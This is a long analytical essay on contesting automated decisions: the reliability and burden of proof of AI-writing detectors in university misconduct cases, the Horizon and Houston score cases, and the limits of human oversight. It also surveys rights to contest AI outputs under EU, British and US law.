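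The care worker would probably do best to use a chatbot to find the safety rules on hoists, check them at the source, and write a short letter that cites them and lists the times of her last four visits. The branch manager could verify everything in the letter, even if she distrusted anything written with AI.

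## The burden of proof when a machine makes the accusation

When software flags a student's essay as AI-written, the accusation consists of a number, which is much harder to check than the care worker's letter.

The side that bears the burden of proof must show that it is right, or it loses the dispute. In a misconduct case, that side is the university. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that many universities use the balance of probabilities, which means they must show that the student more likely cheated than not.

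An AI output can reverse this burden without any change to the rules. An instructor treats an AI detector's flag as proof, the university treats the matter as settled, and the student loses unless she can show that she did not use AI. Some institutions put the reversed burden in writing. Bassett and colleagues quote an American university that makes students "responsible for proving" that their work is original.

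Drafts are the obvious way for a student to prove she did her own work, but she may not have kept any if nobody told her to. They are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI agents can now write and revise a document over time and leave a convincing edit history. A dishonest student with the right software can therefore look more innocent than an honest one without drafts. The accusation can also do harm before anyone rules on it. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* discusses news reports of Australian students who had to prove their innocence, some while their universities withheld their grades.

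The student may not see the evidence. Turnitin, whose AI detector is widely used, shows the AI report only to instructors and administrators, though an instructor can download and share it. Seeing the report might not help much. Plagiarism software identifies an earlier document that both sides can read, but Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) notes that an AI score points to nothing anyone can check. An instructor who cites a detector therefore cannot supply the backup evidence that Walton's model requires.

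### What a detector measures

Chatbots tend to choose likely next words more consistently than people do. Turnitin trained its detector on human and AI writing to recognise such patterns. The software scores each sentence in context from 0 to 1 and labels it as AI if the score passes a threshold. The instructor sees the percentage of sentences with that label.

If 30 of an essay's 40 sentences pass the threshold for being labelled as AI, the report shows 75%. This does not mean there is a 75% chance that the student cheated. A score of 100% means that every sentence the software assessed passed the threshold, and some may only just have passed.

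Turnitin says its detector needs at least 300 words of ordinary prose and hides scores from 1% to 19% because false alarms are a particular risk in that range. It acknowledges that repetitive writing, or a paraphrase that adds no new ideas, can trigger a false flag, and that it cannot always explain an individual result in simple terms. It says instructors should not use the percentage as "the sole basis for action".

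Even when a detector correctly flags a text, it may be unclear whether the student broke a rule. Bassett and colleagues point out that students often use AI for part of the writing rather than all of it, and that universities rarely say exactly what help is allowed. Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores grammar corrections made with Grammarly, a popular writing aid, but will probably flag text that Grammarly generates or paraphrases. A student may not know which of these features she has used.

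### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers usually measure how often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI by using texts from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since people almost certainly wrote them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) does this with applications to an American master's programme in public policy, and *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) with academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compares posts from autism forums on Reddit with posts from similar general forums, but some of the posts are from after 2022.

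| Source | Detector | Texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Its own | 700,000 older academic papers | Under 1% |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero, strict setting | Applications from 2020 to 2022 | 0.8% of applicants |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram | The same applications | 0.3% of applicants |
| Park and colleagues | 13 research detectors | Manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |
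| Chambers and Kelley | OpenAI's detector from 2019 | Posts in autism forums | 1.9% |
| Chambers and Kelley | The same detector | Posts in general forums | 1.5% |

The results for GPTZero and Pangram are impressive, especially since each applicant submitted about five essays and counted as falsely flagged if even one was misjudged. Isley and colleagues also found no higher rate of false flags among international applicants.

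This differs sharply from the best-known study of bias, by Liang and colleagues in 2023. According to Mount Royal University, seven detectors in that study wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since then, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) says that carefully developed ones are not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

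A good result for one detector is weak evidence that another is accurate. Park and colleagues found that professional editing lowered one detector's false-flag rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, although the manuscripts' authors and content stayed the same. The study did not include Turnitin or GPTZero, and one of its authors works for the company that edited the manuscripts. No university would keep a detector that flags every human text for long, but an instructor who pastes an essay into an unfamiliar detector may not know how reliable it is.

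The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. The gap in the Reddit study was small, the detector was built for a much older AI model, and Chambers and Kelley could only infer who was autistic from where people posted.

Bassett and colleagues object that tests on older essays could understate how often detectors flag human writing, because students who now read AI text every day may write more like it. They say nobody can test a detector in real conditions, because nobody knows whether a student or AI wrote the essays. A university could partly solve this problem by running the detector on new essays that students write under supervision.

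Detectors also miss a lot of AI-generated text. Mount Royal University describes a 2024 study by Perkins and colleagues in which Turnitin's accuracy on such text fell from 50% to 7.9% after simple changes such as added spelling mistakes. Turnitin now also checks for text disguised by other software, and it updated its English model in October 2026, so those figures are out of date. The newest models on its published list of detectable models were released in March 2026, so it may miss text that students generate with later ones.

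### What happens with 25,000 essays

Suppose that students submit 25,000 essays, 10% of them written by AI, and that a detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the student-written ones. It would flag 2,000 of the 2,500 AI-written essays and 225 of the 22,500 student-written ones. About one in ten of its 2,225 flags would be false, even though it flags only 1% of student-written essays.

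The share of false flags depends heavily on how many students use AI:

| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 248 | 55% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 225 | 10% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 125 | 1% |

Bassett and colleagues go too far when they use a similar calculation to argue that a score can never meet the balance of probabilities because the university doesn't know how common AI use is. With the error rates in the example, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong as long as AI wrote more than about 1.2% of the essays (0.01/0.81). A university can be fairly confident that the share is higher than that without knowing the exact figure.

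There are better reasons not to punish a student for a flag alone. The 1% false-positive rate is an average and may be higher for people who write as she does. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays from her group, 36% of that group's flags would be false even if 10% of its essays used AI. The university would also be judging her partly by how many of her classmates used AI. With the same essay and the same score, she is probably innocent in the table's first row and almost certainly guilty in its last.

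The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a related problem in 1977. A rodeo sells 499 tickets, but 1,000 people are in the seats. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win a lawsuit against one of them on that basis. A detector's flag is better evidence, because it at least depends on the student's own essay, but she still has no way to answer it.

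A low error rate can also produce many false accusations. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from Washington State University's vice provost, reports that the university ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024. Using a 1% error rate, Davis calculates almost 1,485 false flags. That is slightly too high, since only honest work can be falsely flagged, but even half as many would affect a lot of students.

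### Grounds for an inquiry and grounds for a penalty

A flag can justify asking questions without justifying a punishment. The university needs stronger evidence for a penalty because an honest student can lose her degree, whereas an inquiry takes some of her time and worries her.

In the example, the university could ask all 2,225 flagged students to discuss their essays for fifteen minutes. Suppose that 70% of those who used AI can't explain their work, and that 10% of the honest students can't either, perhaps because they are nervous. That leaves 1,400 students who used AI and about 23 who did not. The share of honest students among those facing a penalty falls from 10% to under 2%.

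The interviews would take more than 550 hours, and 1,100 of the 2,500 AI-written essays would go unpenalized, including the 500 that the detector missed. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors and the interview's errors are unrelated, but a student with limited English might be more likely both to be flagged and to struggle in an interview.

After software flags an essay, instructors often check it for typical signs of AI, such as formulaic phrases. Bassett and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The detector may have reacted to the same features, so finding them adds little evidence. Bassett and colleagues make a similar objection to running the essay through several detectors.

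They also say that no combination of scores, stylistic signs, missing drafts and confessions under pressure can show that misconduct is more likely than not. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because several weak pieces of evidence can be strong together if they are independent. Their article suggests two better kinds of evidence. Invented references are misconduct whether a person or an AI produced them, and a student's inability to discuss her own work is strong evidence that she did not write it.

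Many universities already forbid instructors to rely on a score alone. The University of Melbourne tells staff in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* that a high score is not proof of misconduct. Washington State had such a rule too, but Davis reports that a third of its hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence. The board enforced the rule, but only after those students had been formally accused. The university cancelled its detector contract in February 2026.

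### Newby v. Adelphi

The ruling in a New York lawsuit, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), shows the burden of proof moving step by step. Orion Newby, who brought the suit, was a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University. In November 2024, he submitted a history essay after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme.

The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied it the same day. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written, and he sent the results to the university. Two weeks later the academic integrity officer told him he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

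The professor emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest". He advised Newby to object again, and Newby appealed. Two days later, the officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

In January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined his own accusation and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also broken its own rules. It had neither let Newby consult an adviser of his choice nor considered his detector results, and an appeal to the officer who made the original decision was not meaningful.

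The court did not find that Orion Newby wrote the essay without AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* says it did. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so Marber did not have to decide who wrote the essay. She also did not rule that detectors are unreliable. The two 0% results were no easier to check than the 100% result, but they gave Adelphi a reason to look further.

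The Supreme Court in Nassau County, which decided the case, is a state trial court despite its name, so other courts do not have to follow its decision. Some reports wrongly call the case federal. Newsday reported that Adelphi said it was evaluating the ruling, and did not mention an appeal.

### Other accusations

A Yale student sued in federal court in 2025 after the university suspended him from its executive MBA programme for a year. He alleges that Yale relied on the AI detector GPTZero and treated him unfairly as a non-native English speaker. In a 2026 lawsuit, a University of Michigan student alleges that an instructor mistook the student's formal writing style for AI output. The complaint links that style to anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. These are the students' allegations, not findings by a court.

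Universities can win such cases if their procedures are sound. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, describes a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over alleged AI use in an exam. The professor had no detector result and relied on the student's earlier style and on ideas that the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed the student's complaint because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. How carefully a university handles the appeal may therefore affect the outcome more than whether its evidence is a professor's judgement or a detector score of 100%.

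A chatbot's output about whether it wrote a text may be the weakest evidence of all. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told students that he had pasted their work into ChatGPT, asked whether the chatbot had written it, and given no credit when the answer was yes. The university temporarily withheld some diplomas. It later said that nobody had failed or missed graduation because of this, and it cleared several students.

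Chatbots cannot recognise their own writing, as Bassett and colleagues explain, and they keep no record of it that an instructor could search by asking them. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a lawyer who showed ChatGPT seven excerpts from his own pre-pandemic writing. ChatGPT gave each excerpt at least a 30% chance of being AI-written, and gave one a 60% to 80% chance.

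### What teachers are up against

Teachers have good reason to be suspicious. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in the 2025 admissions cycle submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used it. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted only clear cases. Coursework may differ, but nothing suggests that undisclosed use is rare there.

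Without a detector, teachers rely on their own impressions, which can be worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero classified as AI-written. Shown one essay of each kind, an officer would have picked the AI-written one about 70% of the time. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified nearly a third as human-written.

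The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. In real admissions decisions, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other applicant characteristics. The admissions office had not run a detector or accused anyone, so wrongly suspected applicants would never have known and could not have objected. Dropping detectors removes one source of false accusations, but it can leave unstated suspicions in place.

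Some faculty at Washington State objected when the university cancelled Turnitin's detector mid-semester. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, says they had used the detector as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. They argued that the university was banning this legitimate use because of another use that it already prohibited. They also asked what would replace the detector, especially in online courses that depend on writing.

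This is a fair complaint. Davis tells instructors to redesign their assessments so that some of the work is secure. That would reduce the need for accusations, but many teachers don't have the time. Until they redesign them, a student who uses AI without disclosing it has a good chance of keeping an undeserved mark.

### The Post Office and its computer records

The burden of proof can shift in the same way at work, with much worse results. Of the two best-known cases, one involved ordinary accounting software and the other a statistical model, rather than modern AI. In both, an institution used a computer's output against people who could not examine the system.

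In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to make up any shortfall it showed. Many insisted the money had never gone missing. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon records, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

The law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped that requirement, which the Law Commission had criticised as impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. In principle, a defendant only has to raise a real doubt. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults, and subpostmasters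 had no way to get them.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had created false shortfalls. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

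The presumption has been harder to deal with than the convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat records that software produces. Restoring the old rule would require prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone record and breath test, even when nobody doubts it. A narrower rule could require proof only when the record is central to the case and the accused disputes it, and could oblige the owner to disclose the system's known faults.

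Horizon also shows how repeated accusations can mislead when each is considered alone. Subpostmasters reported being told that nobody else was having problems, so each shortfall looked like one person's dishonesty. A university that handles every detector case separately could miss a pattern in the same way, for example if most students who are flagged and later cleared speak English as a second language.

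### The Houston teachers' scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with what a statistical model predicted. The software company SAS calculated these "value-added" scores and kept its method secret. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. It did not check the scores itself, and teachers could not recalculate their own.

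The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let its main claim go to trial. He reasoned that public-school teachers with a legal interest in keeping their jobs were entitled to fair procedures, and that the procedures were not fair if nobody outside SAS could check the scores. Even a proven mistake might have gone uncorrected, because the district said that recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

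The judge wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of secret scores. He rejected the union's other claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. That October, the two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers had no way to verify them.

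Students at private universities don't have the same constitutional protection, but the judge's reasoning about secret scores applies just as well to them. If an institution cannot let the accused check an output, it can use the output to decide what to investigate, but it has to prove its case with other evidence.

However, disclosing the data and the method would help a student less than it would have helped the teachers. An expert could have used them to recalculate a teacher's score and find any mistake in it. Recalculating a detector's score could show that the software had worked as designed, but not who wrote the essay.

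## What a person needs in order to contest an AI output, and what the law guarantees

Even if Turnitin let a student check every step behind her score, she would still need someone who could drop the accusation. Contestability, the practical ability to get a wrong output changed, requires six things. A person must know that the organisation used AI, see the output and the data behind it, and receive reasons she can answer. She also needs an independent reviewer who can change the result, protection from retaliation, and a remedy that arrives in time.

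The home-care worker who received a score of 79% and a warning could lose her appeal if any one of these parts were missing. Each row of the table shows a case where her agency provides every part except one.

| Missing part | How her appeal fails |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that the agency used AI | She assumes her supervisor thinks she is slow, and argues about his attitude instead of the software's time limits |
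| The output and its data | She knows her score, but not that 20 of her 25 late visits were to the client who needs a hoist |
| Reasons she can answer | The agency sends her all 120 visit times but says only that her work "fell below standard", so she doesn't know what to dispute |
| An independent reviewer with power | Her appeal goes to the supervisor who gave her the warning, or to a manager who agrees with her but cannot withdraw it |
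| Protection from retaliation | She has the evidence but stays silent, because the last colleague who complained lost her weekend shifts |
| A remedy in time | Head office withdraws the warning three months after the agency dismissed her because of it |

Because she needs all six, improving just one may achieve little. Suppose 100 workers receive wrong warnings, and each part works for 80% of the workers who get that far. Only about 26 will have their warnings withdrawn (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If the agency gives everyone perfect reasons, the number rises to about 33.

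*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics and found similar demands. Respondents wanted notice of the decision, an explanation that gives people grounds for a challenge, and a process they can use. Retaliation is a bigger problem at work than in, say, a dispute over a bank loan, because a worker still gets her shifts from the people she has challenged.

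### Transparency, explanation and oversight are not enough

According to *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), most frameworks for responsible AI do not name contestability and tend to treat it as part of transparency or fairness. But an organisation can be transparent about how its software works and explain each output without ever hearing an appeal.

Human oversight is different again. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does. The overseer usually works for the organisation and may never hear from the person affected. Uber's risk team in Kraków was overseeing the company's fraud software even when it closed an account without asking the driver for an explanation.

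*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) compares some of the definitions of contestability that legal scholars and designers have proposed. Marco Almada defines it as the possibility of human intervention, both while developers are building a system and after it has produced a decision. Claudio Sarra replies that contesting a decision takes more than intervention. This seems right, since a reviewer could intervene by rerunning the software without responding to the objection. Kars Alfrink and colleagues describe contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", with a procedure that connects the people affected to the people in control. Their design framework, drawn from earlier research, includes features such as explanations and a way to request human review. These ideas are sensible, but nobody had tested the framework when *Contestable Camera Cars* came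 out.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) notes that most research deals with challenges made after a decision. Almada's emphasis on earlier stages is useful when a mistake affects many people. If twenty-five minutes is too short for every client with a hoist, the care worker's successful appeal removes one warning but leaves the time limit in place for her colleagues.

A legal right to contest can also be too vague to use. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish laws that set out a procedure from laws that don't, and laws that define what counts as a wrong decision from laws that leave this open. American credit-card law, for example, gives the card company a deadline for investigating a disputed charge and stops it from collecting the money in the meantime. A worker who has a "right to contest" but no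 set procedure may have to keep working under a disputed warning while her employer decides what the right means.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments require human oversight in the hope that it will prevent unfair decisions in the first place. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on this subject. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such policies can make matters worse:

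1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.
3. Oversight therefore leaves in place the harm that made it seem necessary.
4. The promise of oversight reassures the public and the courts, and shifts blame from leaders and vendors to frontline staff.
5. Human-oversight policies therefore help to legitimise flawed algorithms.

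Green illustrates the first premise with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the public depends on judges to notice when it is wrong.

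To support the second premise, Green cites research on automation bias and evidence that people often override algorithms for bad reasons. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong outputs more.

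Some later evidence supports him. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and increased it where the AI was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but that doesn't follow, because a team can do worse than an excellent AI system alone and still do better than it did with a mediocre one.

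Sterz and colleagues think the evidence is more mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A naviHealth coordinator who knew a patient needed more time but could be fired for exceeding the target may have had the knowledge and intention without much freedom to act on them.

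This reply narrows the second premise but does not refute Green's recommendation. He agrees that oversight might be improved, but wants agencies to prove it works before relying on it.

Green's third premise assumes that overseers are there to catch mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people can have many roles in an automated process, such as slowing a decision down, treating the person affected with respect, or answering for the result. A manager who cannot improve on a score may still be useful in these ways, but that does little to help a worker who has lost her job over a mistake.

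The research on overseers also applies less to appeals, because most people in the experiments had only the output and the case file. Someone who contests a decision can bring evidence that neither the software nor the reviewer had. Green doubts that reviews after the fact help much. One reason is that many people lack the means or knowledge to request one, which is a serious problem. The other is that reviewers are bad at judging algorithms, but this applies less to the care worker's appeal, because the branch manager only has to find out whether the client needs a hoist.

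For the fourth premise, Green describes a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system. The detectives still had a duty to check the match, but blaming them alone would leave other detectives using the same software. Cases like this show that leaders can use oversight to deflect blame, but not how many agencies would have rejected a flawed algorithm without the reassurance of an oversight policy.

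Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, test how staff work with it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already approves surveillance technology in a similar way. This could keep a bad system out of use, but a person who receives a wrong output from an approved system would still need a way to contest it.

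Generative AI makes oversight harder. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that people can oversee a tool that produces a score for a well-defined task, but not one that does their analysis for them, because checking the analysis properly would take the time the tool was supposed to save. This conclusion is too strong for outputs that are quick to verify, such as a quotation with a page number. It applies better to a summary of a hundred documents, because a reviewer may have to read all of them to discover what the summary left out.

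### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general right to contest. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

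Green worries about the word "solely", as do Wilson and colleagues, because an organisation might avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each output without examining it. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 with its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant their score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret and said that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it hadn't calculated it.

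The court did not say exactly how strong the influence must be, but it noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a university that punishes nearly every student whom an outside detector flags could have trouble arguing that its staff make the decisions. It is less clear how the ruling applies when an employer runs the software itself, but the Amsterdam rulings on Uber suggest courts will look at what the human reviewers actually did.

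In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data was used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. The care worker, for example, might be told, "If the software had allowed forty minutes for the client with the hoist, you would have scored 96%."

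If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This is better for the person affected than letting the company decide, but it may take months.

The GDPR gives people good rights to their data and to the reasons for decisions. They can request their personal data even when a human made the decision, and organisations normally have a month to respond. But the GDPR does not require the reviewer to be independent. Article 22 has no specific protection against retaliation, and it protects only the person the decision is about. A patient might be able to use it to challenge a sepsis alert, but the nurse who has to follow the alert cannot.

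### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers more of the six parts. It applies to people who find work through platforms such as Uber, including the self-employed. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

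The directive also requires that a person, not software, decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and that the platform give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. It must correct a decision that violated the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It may not punish workers for using these rights. The main gap is that the platform reviews its own decisions.

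EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries met the deadline"). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. A month before the deadline, Germany still had no draft bill, and the upper house of parliament had called on the government to present one (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline*.

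These delays matter because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) note in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and most live in countries that missed the deadline. These workers can still use the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did in Amsterdam.

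The directive also leaves out most ordinary employees. If the care worker found her clients through an app, the directive would require the platform to give her written reasons for closing her account. It would not require this of a traditional agency that dismissed her over the same score, though national employment law might require reasons or a hearing.

### The AI Act's delayed protections

The EU's AI Act covers both groups of workers, but its most relevant duties have not yet taken effect. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, so having a person present is not enough.

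The Act also expects overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on outputs (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness alone may not help much.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, and organisations must tell people when one of the listed systems helps to make a decision about them.

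An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes employment and education, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. This later date will probably apply to many hospital alerts, although emergency triage systems are on the earlier list. That list also covers software that grades students or detects cheating "during tests", so it may not cover detectors that check essays written at home.

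Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a significant decision about them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human clearly made the decision. But it covers only explanation, so a worker would need another law to get the decision changed.

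It is unclear how useful Article 86 is before December 2027. Its start date was 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendment leaves any date it does not mention unchanged. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a worker who cites Article 86 now may struggle to show that it covers the system in question.

Many older systems may not be covered by these rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if developers substantially modify them later. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private care agency could buy scheduling software in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. Developers update software often, so people will probably dispute which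 updates count as substantial modifications.

### Britain and the American states

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions in most situations, with tighter limits if the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

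These safeguards apply when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. This should stop employers from counting an unthinking click on "approve" as meaningful involvement, but the Act leaves much of the term's meaning to regulators, ministers and courts. British courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

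The United States has no general equivalent, so a worker's rights depend on where she lives. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The state also forbids uses of AI that have discriminatory effects, but does not give every worker a right to appeal. New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring and promotion software. An audit may show that the software treats groups unequally, but it won't show whether an individual applicant's score was wrong.

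From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will go further by requiring larger businesses to notify workers before using automated technology for significant employment decisions, and to explain those decisions on request. Workers will often be able either to opt out or to appeal to a person who can overturn the result, though there are exceptions for some hiring and work-assignment tools.

The California rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The branch manager with an "approve" button and no visit records would fail this test. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that provided for appeals, with human review where feasible, but legislators postponed it before it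 took effect.

Several states also reserve certain medical decisions for clinicians. In California, since 2025, only a physician or other qualified clinician may decide on medical grounds that a health insurer will refuse, delay or change care. AI tools that insurers use in these decisions must consider the patient's own circumstances and cannot rely solely on group data. Arizona has a similar rule about refusals. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it.

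The California law is aimed at problems like those at naviHealth, but it might have changed little there. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, and a rule about who signs refusals would not have affected the company's targets for coordinators. Green's objection applies here too, because the company could still say that a clinician made the final decision.

### Who can use these rights

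The table shows the main protections for each group, leaving out collective agreements and most general employment law.

| Group | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Explanation, human review and challenge if software effectively decides; AI Act duties mostly from December 2027 | Similar rights if no person was meaningfully involved | Notice in Illinois; notice, explanation and often an appeal in California from January 2027 |
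| Platform workers | The same, plus written reasons and a reply within two weeks where countries have adopted the directive | Same as employees | California's rules also cover independent contractors |
| Clinicians told to follow an output | Employers must give overseers training and authority, mostly from August 2028 | No specific right to override in the data law | Some states require a clinician to make insurers' medical refusals |
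| Students | Same GDPR rights as employees; AI Act duties for listed uses from December 2027 | Similar rights if no person was meaningfully involved | Fair procedure at public universities; mainly the university's own rules at private ones, as in *Newby* |

American students may also be able to see a detector's report. Federal law lets them inspect the education records their university keeps about them, which would probably include a report in a misconduct file. They cannot use that law to overturn a grade they disagree with, but they could use the report to prepare an appeal.

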